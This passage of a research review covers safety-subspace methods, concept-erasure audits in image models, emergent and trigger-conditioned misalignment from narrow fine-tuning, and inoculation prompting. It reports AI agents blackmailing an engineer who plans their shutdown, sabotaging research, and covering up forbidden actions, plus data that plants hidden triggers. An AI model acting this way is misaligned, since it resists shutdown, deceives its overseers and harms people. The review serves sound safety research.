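*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) fits this reading, although its title suggests the opposite of Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion. It studied safety training with LoRA, which confines a weight change to a few dimensions. The similarity between the change and the main directions of the model's existing weights was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when all the weights were trained. LoRA also changed the model's internal states on benign inputs less. So a suitable training method can keep new safety behaviour largely separate from existing abilities, whether or not the old safety behaviour was separate from them.

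### What remains in dispute

The remaining disagreement is about activations. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that language models do not separate "safe" and "unsafe" activation modes. If this means that no linear score can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, AlphaSteer is strong evidence against it, since its single score per layer blocked most of seven unfamiliar kinds of attack without affecting mathematics. The two teams also measured activations at different points, with Sheng and colleagues using the last prompt token and Ponkshe and colleagues mainly using the last generated token.

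What AlphaSteer's score detects is less clear. Half of its harmful training prompts come from a collection of jailbreaks, while most of the benign ones are ordinary instructions. The score could therefore partly track jailbreak style, such as role-play or odd formatting, instead of the harm in the request. The utility tests would hardly reveal this, because they contain few harmless prompts written in that style. Canesse and colleagues' benign neighbours, which copy the structure of harmful requests, come closer to testing it.

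These methods might also miss a safety region that does exist. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that raw activations mix many concepts, so a safety subspace identified directly from them will always have some error. It proves that a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, can make this error as small as desired. But the proof assumes that safety-relevant features exist, so it can't show that they do.

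One experiment could settle most of these questions. Researchers would record one model's activations at the same token for three groups of prompts: harmful requests, benign prompts matched to them in wording and structure, and ordinary text. They would fit AlphaSteer's score on some topics, such as weapons and fraud, and test it on others, such as poisons and hacking. They would then fine-tune the model on harmless data and test the score again without refitting it. Finally, they would delete the directions the score uses and, as a control, random directions of equal size and equal weight in the activations, and measure the effects on refusals, mathematics and general knowledge.

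If the score separated harmful requests from similar benign ones on new topics, still did so after the fine-tuning, and deleting it changed only refusals, Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion about activations would be wrong. If it worked only on familiar topics or needed refitting after each round of training, AlphaSteer would be a useful classifier for one version of one model, and it would protect only benign prompts similar to those in the sample used to build it. If the score were stable but its directions also mattered for mathematics, that would mean models represent harm consistently but use the same directions for other tasks.

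## Audits of side effects in image models after concept erasure

Safety edits are easier to audit in image models than in language models, because a classifier can check whether an edited model still produces a wine glass when prompted for one. Several groups have used classifiers to measure the damage from other researchers' erasure methods.

Audits differ from a method's own benchmark mainly in which concepts they check after the edit. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes early evaluations as using a few direct prompts for the target and coarse quality scores on generic prompts. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compared the tests in nine papers that propose erasure methods. Six of the papers checked whether the edited model could still draw randomly chosen concepts, but none checked concepts similar to the erased one. The nine don't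 include SPEED, which Li and colleagues did test on similar characters. Audits also run every method on the same targets, usually at its default settings, which penalises methods with poor defaults.

### Red cars and red buses

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark built from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as "vehicle" and "furniture". A prompt can give an object a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic), or leave any of these out. Each object therefore has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056 prompts.

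The audit covered six methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4: UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts. Each prompt was used to generate four images, and CLIP and three visual question-answering models checked what they showed. The four checkers largely agreed, and the figures below come from CLIP.

| Method | Erased object still drawn | Other objects still drawn | Vehicles drawn after erasing "vehicle" | Attribute appears on the other object |
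|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 94.2% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 95.4% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 91.6% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 94.8% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 94.0% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 93.2% | 60.0% |

Erasing "car" should remove all 64 versions of a car, and erasing "red car" should leave a red bus unchanged. But after "car" was erased, a model could still draw a red car, and erasing "red car" altered pictures of a red bus. Cars were among the hardest objects to remove. After "car" was erased, prompts for cars still produced them 34.5% of the time with UCE and 81.3% with SPM.

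The text encoder probably explains this. The vector for "car" changes when "red" comes before it, so an edit aimed at "car" alone may miss "red car". "Red car" and "red bus" share a word, so their vectors probably overlap a good deal.

Erasing an object most damaged the objects similar to it, whether Saha and colleagues measured similarity by comparing text vectors or by counting the attributes that differed. Erasing "cup" cut the accuracy for "wine glass" from 91.2% to between 41.5% and 47.4%, depending on the erasure method.

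The overall damage is puzzlingly large, however. Most of the other objects have little to do with the target, so an average of 53–67% implies severe damage to unrelated objects too. With the same 79 objects and base model, Wei and colleagues found that UCE lowered accuracy on random objects only from 94.4% to 93.4%. Saha and colleagues' longer prompts may explain some of the difference, but the unedited model handled those prompts well. Saha and colleagues' finding that near neighbours are damaged most is therefore more reliable than their averages.

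Erasing a whole category by name usually left the models able to generate its members. In seven of the 11 categories, models edited with every method still produced members of the category in more than 80% of cases. For kitchen objects and indoor objects, the rate fell to between 57% and 66%. These results are failures to erase, not side effects, but they show how closely the edits were tied to particular words.

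The last measure used prompts that paired the target with another object, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". After "couch" was erased, the plant could turn blue. In another case, "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird. Saha and colleagues traced this to cross-attention, where the attention for "wooden" had shifted to the part of the picture containing the bird. They report that size leaked to the other object most often, but it already did so in 55.3% of the unedited model's pictures. Colour leakage rose from 20.4% before the edits to 45.5–50.1% after them.

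Some leakage may be unavoidable. If an edit removes the couch but leaves the word "blue" in the prompt, the model can apply the colour only to other parts of the image. This leakage affects only prompts that mention the target, so a user who never asks for a couch won't encounter it.

### Erasing one concept and measuring all the others

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped the damage more systematically. They chose 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. For each concept $j$ they generated 500 pictures and recorded $G_0(j)$, the share in which a classifier ranked the right label among its top five. They then erased one concept $e$, measured all 25 again, and repeated this for every other concept. The damage that erasing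 $e$ does to $j$ is

$$\Delta(e,j)=G_0(j)-G_e(j).$$

If each concept is a point and each $\Delta(e,j)$ is the weight of an arrow from $e$ to $j$, the results form a graph.

Most of the large side effects were on concepts in the same group as the erased one. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, sharply reduced the model's ability to draw the other four dogs, but left most trucks, instruments and buildings about as recognisable as before. Erasing one concept could also harm a second much more than erasing the second harmed the first.

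Unlike the other concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) got worse after almost any erasure, including those of Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns and nudity. The model had learned both poorly. Even before an edit, the classifier recognised them in only about 60% of pictures, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, the weak concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", and almost any erasure made them worse too.

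The measure may exaggerate both findings. A picture of a church can get noticeably worse and still have "church" among the classifier's top five labels, whereas a picture of an oboe that barely made the top five will drop out after a slight change. Slight, uniform damage would therefore show up mainly in the weak concepts. Bui and colleagues' other scores support this reading to some extent. The classifier's confidence showed weak effects on distant concepts, and they claim only that an erasure does not *strongly* affect these concepts.

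### Choosing what replaces the target

Bui and colleagues then compared seven replacements for one target in each group: a synonym, two related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

Replacing the erased concept with a synonym caused the least damage but hardly erased anything. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as the empty prompt. The general category, such as "dog" for "English springer", still damaged related concepts, although it seems a natural choice and SPEED used it for Snoopy. A close relative that was not a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", protected other concepts best in all five groups.

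This fits the formula for interference between predictions, since the model's predictions for two spaniels are already similar and replacing one with the other takes a smaller change to the weights. The approach is limited in safety work, though, because replacing a celebrity with a lookalike might leave images of everyone else unaffected but would put another real person in the picture.

Bui and colleagues turned the finding into a method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for a replacement $c'$ while it trains the weights $\theta$:

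$$\min_\theta\,\max_{c'}\;\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon^*(c')\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c')-\epsilon^*(c')\|^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon^*$ is the original model's prediction and $c$ is the target. The search seeks a replacement $c'$ that makes the sum large. The first term is small for synonyms of the target, so the search avoids them. The second is large for concepts that the edit is currently disturbing, which tend to be closely related to the target. Training then reduces both terms, which moves the target towards the replacement and repairs the edit's damage to the replacement. The replacement can be a blend of several concepts drawn from the 100 candidates most similar to the target.

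The AGE paper tests its method on ten ImageNet classes, erasing five at once and keeping the other five. AP is an earlier method from the same group.

| Method | Erased classes removed | Retained classes still drawn | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.4% | 97.6% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 100.0% | 49.5% | 19.1 |
| Ablating | 96.8% | 66.5% | 16.6 |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% | 16.9 |
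| AP | 96.1% | 79.9% | 16.3 |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 16.1 |

AGE beats AP by almost 16 percentage points on the retained classes, at nearly the same level of erasure. But this is AGE's own benchmark, and the candidates came from the same list of 1,000 ImageNet classes as the test classes. When Bui and colleagues took candidates from common English words instead, the share of retained classes still generated fell from 94.4% to 85.4% in one run, which was far above ESD's 56.1%.

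AGE's advantage over ESD also shrank in harder tests. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, AGE kept 83.4% and ESD kept 75.5%. When each method erased all 25 concepts in the graph together, AGE kept 91.8% of 75 other classes and ESD kept 72.1%, but AGE removed only 65.6% of the targets, compared with 78.3% for ESD.

The table also shows that damage is not always local. Most methods badly damaged the retained classes, even though the ten classes include subjects as unrelated as a church, a parachute, a French horn and a fish. Erasing five concepts together appears to spread harm further than erasing one.

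### Damage that average scores miss

Ablating concepts raised FID on ordinary captions by half a point, from 16.1 to 16.6, while accuracy on the retained classes fell from 97.6% to 66.5%. An average over everyday captions barely changes with such a loss. If one caption in 200 mentions an object that the edited model can no longer draw at all, average accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

Wei and colleagues tested whether erasing an object affects similar objects more than random ones, using 206 concepts and five erasure methods. For each erased object, they compared the five most similar objects with random ones. The unedited model drew both kinds equally well. After the edits, accuracy on similar objects was 86.0% with UCE, 79.4% with MACE and 74.6% with ESD, which was 7 to 13 points lower than on random objects. ESD reduced accuracy on similar objects the most of the three, but its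 FID against real photographs improved from 42.9 to 34.8.

One audit also examined what the models draw when a prompt leaves a detail such as gender unspecified, which is the closest these audits come to testing the unconditional prior. It compared pictures of "a person" with pictures of men and of women. The unedited model's pictures were closer to those of men by 0.005 in CLIP similarity, and ESD widened the gap to between 0.007 and 0.014 in all five kinds of erasure. It is unclear whether a viewer would notice the difference. The paper also reports that ESD increased ethnic bias, but the gaps in its table of CLIP scores are no larger than before.

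CLIP can check whether a picture looks more like a tiger than a cheetah, but it can miss distortions, because a tiger with a misshapen leg still looks more like a tiger. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, found that UCE barely reduced CLIP's accuracy on objects similar to the target. But when they scored visible distortions with a model trained on human judgements, the pictures had become clearly worse. Eleven people who compared pictures side by side also preferred the original model's. When the erased concept was "cat", adding similar animals such as tigers and panthers to the retain set only partly reduced the damage, and cats began to reappear.

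Most detectors also look for one object at a time. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, from which different methods had removed nudity, on harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". After erasure with AdvUnlearn, the model drew single objects as well as before, but its success rate with two objects fell from 35.1% to 19.9%. On another benchmark, its score for giving objects the right colour fell by half.

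UCE and SPM stayed close to the original model on average. SPM's result is surprising because it did worst at preserving other objects in Saha and colleagues' tests. Despite its good average, UCE dropped from 35.1% to 26.8% on two-object prompts.

Bananas and dogs are not neighbours of nudity, so this damage isn't local in Bui and colleagues' sense. It does resemble what happened to the oboe, in that the edit did more harm to what the model was already worse at. Before the edit, the model could draw almost any single object but could draw two together only about a third of the time.

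In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the class an edit harmed most instead of the average harm. They generated 240 pictures of every class with each model, averaged the pictures' CLIP vectors into a prototype, and assigned real photographs to the class with the nearest prototype. If an edit distorts how the model depicts a class, that class's prototype moves and accuracy falls. After SPM erased nudity, accuracy on one of ten everyday classes fell by 18.9 points, although FID between the old and new pictures was only 3.6. The worst of ten classes will always look bad to some extent, and rerunning the unedited model with new random seeds would show how much of the drop is chance. They did run that control for a separate analysis of 10,000 users' prompts, and found that new seeds barely changed how often various visual features appeared, while most of the edits changed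 some features a great deal.

| Audit and method | Broad measure | Before | After | Narrower measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, MACE | Random objects drawn | 94.4% | 91.6% | Similar objects drawn | 94.5% | 79.4% |
| Amara and colleagues, UCE | Similar objects, by CLIP | 85.0% | 82.7% | Freedom from distortion, "cat" erased | 87.7 | 72.4 |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues, AdvUnlearn | FID, ordinary captions | 17.9 | 18.5 | Two objects drawn together | 35.1% | 19.9% |

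Few audits cover newer image models, and almost all of these figures come from Stable Diffusion v1.4. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) erased several objects at once from the larger SDXL to benchmark its own method. UCE and RECE severely degraded the model, raising FID from 11.9 to 37.4 and 35.7 respectively, while ESD, SPM and MACE kept it between 13.9 and 14.5. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, FID scores about as close to the original model's accompanied heavy losses among retained classes, so the three lower scores are weak evidence that SDXL could still generate objects similar to the erased ones.

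## Fine-tuning studies of whether narrow training stays narrow

In projected training methods such as NSPO, engineers specify inputs that the training must not affect. In ordinary fine-tuning, they only supply examples of one behaviour, and gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the loss on those examples. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can then make a language model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Conversely, safety training meant to be general may not carry over to situations unlike its examples.

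### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the first problem in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on requests for Python code, paired with replies that always contained a security hole the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards they asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". The results included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

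Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the harmful dataset's requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The second control contains the same answers as the harmful dataset, so insecure code can't be the whole cause of the misalignment. They suggested that the model picks up the malicious intent that an unrequested security hole implies.

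Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the effect in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, using four datasets, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Another model judged the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions.

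| Subject of training | General questions, harmless version | General questions, harmful version | Questions on the subject, harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| Legal advice | 0.33% | 25.29% | 22.73% |
| Medical advice | 0.00% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| Security advice | 0.12% | 26.25% | 16.83% |

For the three kinds of advice, training on harmless versions had almost no effect, so the harmful content caused the spread. For code, the harmless version produced a third of the effect of the harmful one. Each figure comes from a single run.

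The legal and security models misbehaved more often on unrelated questions than on the subject they were trained on. This is partly because many of their answers on that subject were incoherent (44% for security) and didn't count. Even so, the pattern differs from that of factual edits, which do the most damage close to their target.

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in a single domain, such as cybersecurity. This is closer to a safety edit in reverse than training on insecure code or bad advice is, and it too could cause broad misalignment. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that broad misalignment appears more readily when the test prompts have a similar underlying structure to the training prompts, and when they leave more room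 for a coherent harmful answer.

### Why the general solution comes more easily

A model trained on bad legal advice usually becomes generally misaligned, though it could in principle learn only to give bad legal advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why in 2026. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of their findings, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights, measured by its norm, and is a more stable solution than the narrow behaviour. A KL penalty on drift from the original model suppressed the general misalignment, but the misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

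The algebra of null-space edits suggests why the narrow solution requires a larger edit. The more the target input has in common with the inputs that must stay unaffected, the larger the edit has to be. Prompts to a chat model have a good deal in common, including at least the fact that an assistant is about to answer.

Suppose the training prompts have the key $(0.8,0.6,0)$, where the first coordinate is common to all prompts and the second belongs to legal questions. An edit that avoids the common coordinate must be $1/0.6\approx1.67$ times as long as the smallest edit with the same effect on the training prompts. The smallest edit also produces 64% of that effect on a cookery question with the key $(0.8,0,0.6)$. In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from no change finds this smallest edit, so the cookery question is affected too. Language models are not linear, so this example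 only illustrates the mechanism.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features that could be the common coordinate. In four open models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models to nearly normal rates of misbehaviour. If one existing feature can turn on misbehaviour across subjects, strengthening it is probably easier than building a new rule for legal questions.

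Adjusting the learning rate doesn't seem to help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss as low.

Kaczér and colleagues tested their own KL penalty, computed on the training data. On the legal-advice dataset, it cut misalignment on general questions from 25.29% to 2.21%, but it also cut misalignment on legal questions from 22.73% to 8.73%. Their harmful datasets stand in for any narrow behaviour a customer might want a model to learn, so the drop on legal questions counts as a failure to learn. The penalty also kept the model from learning arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, where it scored 0–1%, compared with 30–38% after ordinary fine-tuning. It did not hurt performance on question answering in Faroese, a more realistic new task. A KL penalty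 computed on the training data limits the intended change as well as the unintended one, as it did in the comparison with NSPO.

Adding harmless examples worked better. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, excluded refusals, and mixed the remaining examples into the training data at 5%. With fine-tuning on legal advice, misalignment fell to 0.79% on general questions but stayed at 21.73% on legal questions. So a narrow solution exists, and training can reach it if the data include examples of what should stay the same.

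### Traces on unrelated text

Questions reveal a change only if someone asks the right ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked inside the model instead, and theirs is the closest measurement in a language model to a shifted unconditional prior. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations in the middle layer:

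$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average over texts of }\big(h_j^{\text{after}}-h_j^{\text{before}}\big).$$

Near the start of a text, the model has almost no context to respond to, so any consistent difference there is a change in its general prior, whatever comes later in the text.

The researchers then translated these averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the results were "Culinary" and similar tokens. Adding the average to the model's activations while it wrote made its answers resemble the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista, it wrote a cake recipe.

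To test this at scale, they gave the activation results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. The models had been trained on false facts, harmful advice, a preference for cats or a word-guessing game. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions to the models.

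A readable trace need not affect what a model writes, so Minder and colleagues also removed it. With $u$ for the direction of $\bar\delta$, scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model by

$$h^{\text{after}}-u\,u^\top\big(h^{\text{after}}-h^{\text{before}}\big),$$

which restores the old value along that one direction. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. For the Qwen and Llama models, they predicted ordinary web text better. The narrow training had therefore slightly worsened their predictions on text unrelated to it, which is a change in the prior in the sense used for language models here. For Gemma the test was inconclusive, because restoring other directions did about as much harm.

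Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. They therefore tried adding ordinary web texts, up to 80,000 of them, to 40,000 documents containing false facts. One web text for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. The smallest Llama model lost its trace at the one-to-ten ratio but also learned the false facts less well. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

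### Benign data can hide the change

When an average over unrelated text returns to normal, the model may have lost the tendency, or it may now show the tendency only in certain contexts. Minder and colleagues' measurement can't distinguish these cases, but experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show that the second can happen.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of harmless chat and Betley and colleagues' insecure code. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When the same questions came with an instruction to answer in a Python string, which resembles the training examples, 25.0% of the answers were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the figure was still 22.3%. They call this conditional misalignment.

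The trigger can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally every time. With "fishing trip" in place of "road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The bad answers went beyond food, so the model had learned a broad kind of misbehaviour with a narrow trigger.

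Training on harmless examples after the harmful ones worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless examples, misalignment was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction. Most of that 0.41% came from two of the eight questions. A rate that low would still matter in a widely used product, but it is small compared with the 25% from mixing.

In the terms used for image models, mixing restored something like the prior and left the conditional behaviour changed. That would be the ideal result for a desired edit, but here the changed conditional behaviour is harmful, and testing the model only on ordinary prompts would miss it.

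### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses the same separation on purpose. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples, then remove it when people use the model. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths problems, written in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" came before each example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

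They explain this by how surprising the training text is. The loss on a correct token $w$ is $-\log P(w)$, and its derivative with respect to the model's raw score for a token $v$ is

$$P(v)-\mathbf 1[v=w],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, training pushes its score up with a force of 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, the force is only 0.05, and the model has little reason to become more Spanish in general.

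Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by creating a new association. They taught a model to write in capitals when the system prompt called the model Alice, and in Spanish when it called the model Bob. Instructions that relied on these names worked as inoculations after this training but not before it. In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies that were both playful and brief, with an instruction that asked for brevity. The model kept almost all the playfulness and hardly any of the brevity. Instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it more afterwards.

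The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, although the models still wrote insecure code. An instruction very similar to a successful one, but with no mention of the coding errors, had no such effect. Results vary considerably between studies. With almost the same wording, Kaczér and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5-7B's misalignment after training on bad legal advice only from 25.29% to 16.46%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports average misalignment of 1.2% for the same model on five harmful datasets. That study used a learning rate a tenth as high, which may explain some of the difference.

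Certain prompts can bring the trait back. When Kwon and colleagues restored the malicious-assistant instruction, misalignment rose from 1.2% to 48.1%. Some of that increase may be obedience, since the instruction openly asks for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to obedience. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

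Inoculation can even raise the worst-case rate of an unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 answers match details of Hitler's life and share an unusual reply format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies in that format. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and in seven of them the rate fell to 1% or less. When the instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also raised the rate. An inoculation about well-known people of the twentieth century worked better, and the persona returned only under instructions very close to the original.

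Training a model on its own replies reduces the problem. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 trained on another model's replies gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt. When trained on its own replies, it gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time under that prompt, and never under a harmless variant or a variant with the opposite meaning.

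It is not obvious from the wording why "truth-seeking" should act as a trigger. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations under various prompts with its average activation on the inoculated training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation with the rate of misalignment was 0.89 for activation similarity and 0.67 for text similarity. For inoculated capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. They chose the layer that gave the best correlation, which somewhat inflates the activation figures, but hardly enough to explain the gap for capitals. The result resembles the linear case, in which an edit's effect on an unlisted input depends on how much that input's key overlaps with the target's, however different the two inputs look to a reader.

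### Safety training that stays too narrow

Developers of chat models more often face the opposite problem, in which safety training does not carry over to situations it didn't cover. In Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment, a model works as an autonomous agent in a fictional company and can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They argue that outside the situations this training covers, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

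The obvious fix was to train on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
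| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test's removed only a third of the misalignment. Adding reasons to the replies reduced it far more, but training on scenarios like the test's did not improve the models' results in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

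In the advice data, which look nothing like the test, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. This dataset also gave the best overall result on an audit. Its success depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour (its constitution). Without that step, misalignment was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the dataset's difference from the test doesn't explain why it worked.

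Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change a model's prior. Before any chat training, they trained the model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, so later experience is a fair test of how broadly they work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is one developer's judgement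 of its own models, but it has little reason to exaggerate such a problem.

Safety training can spread further than that. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in long audit conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers had already defined each failure and could measure it, whereas nobody had yet noticed the gap in Claude 4's training.

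### What decides how far training spreads

Tan and colleagues' idea of surprise explains much of both failures. A chat model would hardly ever write insecure code or poisonous recipes unprompted, so training on them puts strong pressure on the model to change. In Kutasov and colleagues' first repair, the model itself wrote the replies, and it already behaved well in 78% of cases. Such replies are barely surprising, so training on them puts little pressure on the model to change.

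Kutasov and colleagues also found that putting an instruction to stop at nothing in front of examples of good behaviour reduced misalignment further, which fits this explanation too. This is inoculation in reverse, because the instruction makes the good reply less expected. They credit the ethical reasoning in the better replies, but their comparisons don't separate the two explanations, since replies with more reasoning were probably also less like what the model would have written. Researchers could test this by comparing datasets with and without reasoning that have the same initial loss.

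Where the change ends up seems to depend on whether the data contain a cue that separates the trained cases from the rest, not on surprise. In the recipe data, fish distinguished the poisonous recipes, and the model learned to misbehave around fish. In Claude 4's safety training, the absence of tools may have been such a cue. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary harmful requests and varied the system prompts. The model then improved faster on the agentic tests, although the tools were of no use for the requests. Engineers should therefore include contrasting examples to keep a change narrow, or vary everything except the behaviour to make it general.

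The form of the training data also matters, but studies don't yet agree on how. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the misaligned features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, however, stories and documents did change how the assistant behaved. Those texts were about AI, and often about Claude by name, which may be why they affected the assistant.

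Removing the examples that show a trait does not always remove the trait either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied habits that Google's Gemini picked up in fine-tuning, including blackmail in the agentic test and confusion about the date. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the training data left these two habits in place, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the replies removed both habits. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining replies carry the habits.

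## Probes for erased knowledge that remains in the model

Most of the methods described so far try to preserve the model's prior, including its unwanted content, so even a successful edit may leave the model able to produce it. The misspelling that brought back the Nike logo in Flux was a small example. Several groups have searched edited models for this remaining ability, and their results bear on whether edits should preserve the prior at all.

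### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways in which an erasure can work. Avoidance steers the model away from a concept it can still produce, while removal lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood.

The guidance formula, which aims at $p(x)\,p(c|x)^\gamma$ with $p(x)$ as the prior, makes the difference clearer. Take a picture of Snoopy, $x_S$, and a picture of an ordinary beagle, $x_B$. Their relative chance is

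$$\frac{p(x_S)}{p(x_B)}\left(\frac{p(c|x_S)}{p(c|x_B)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

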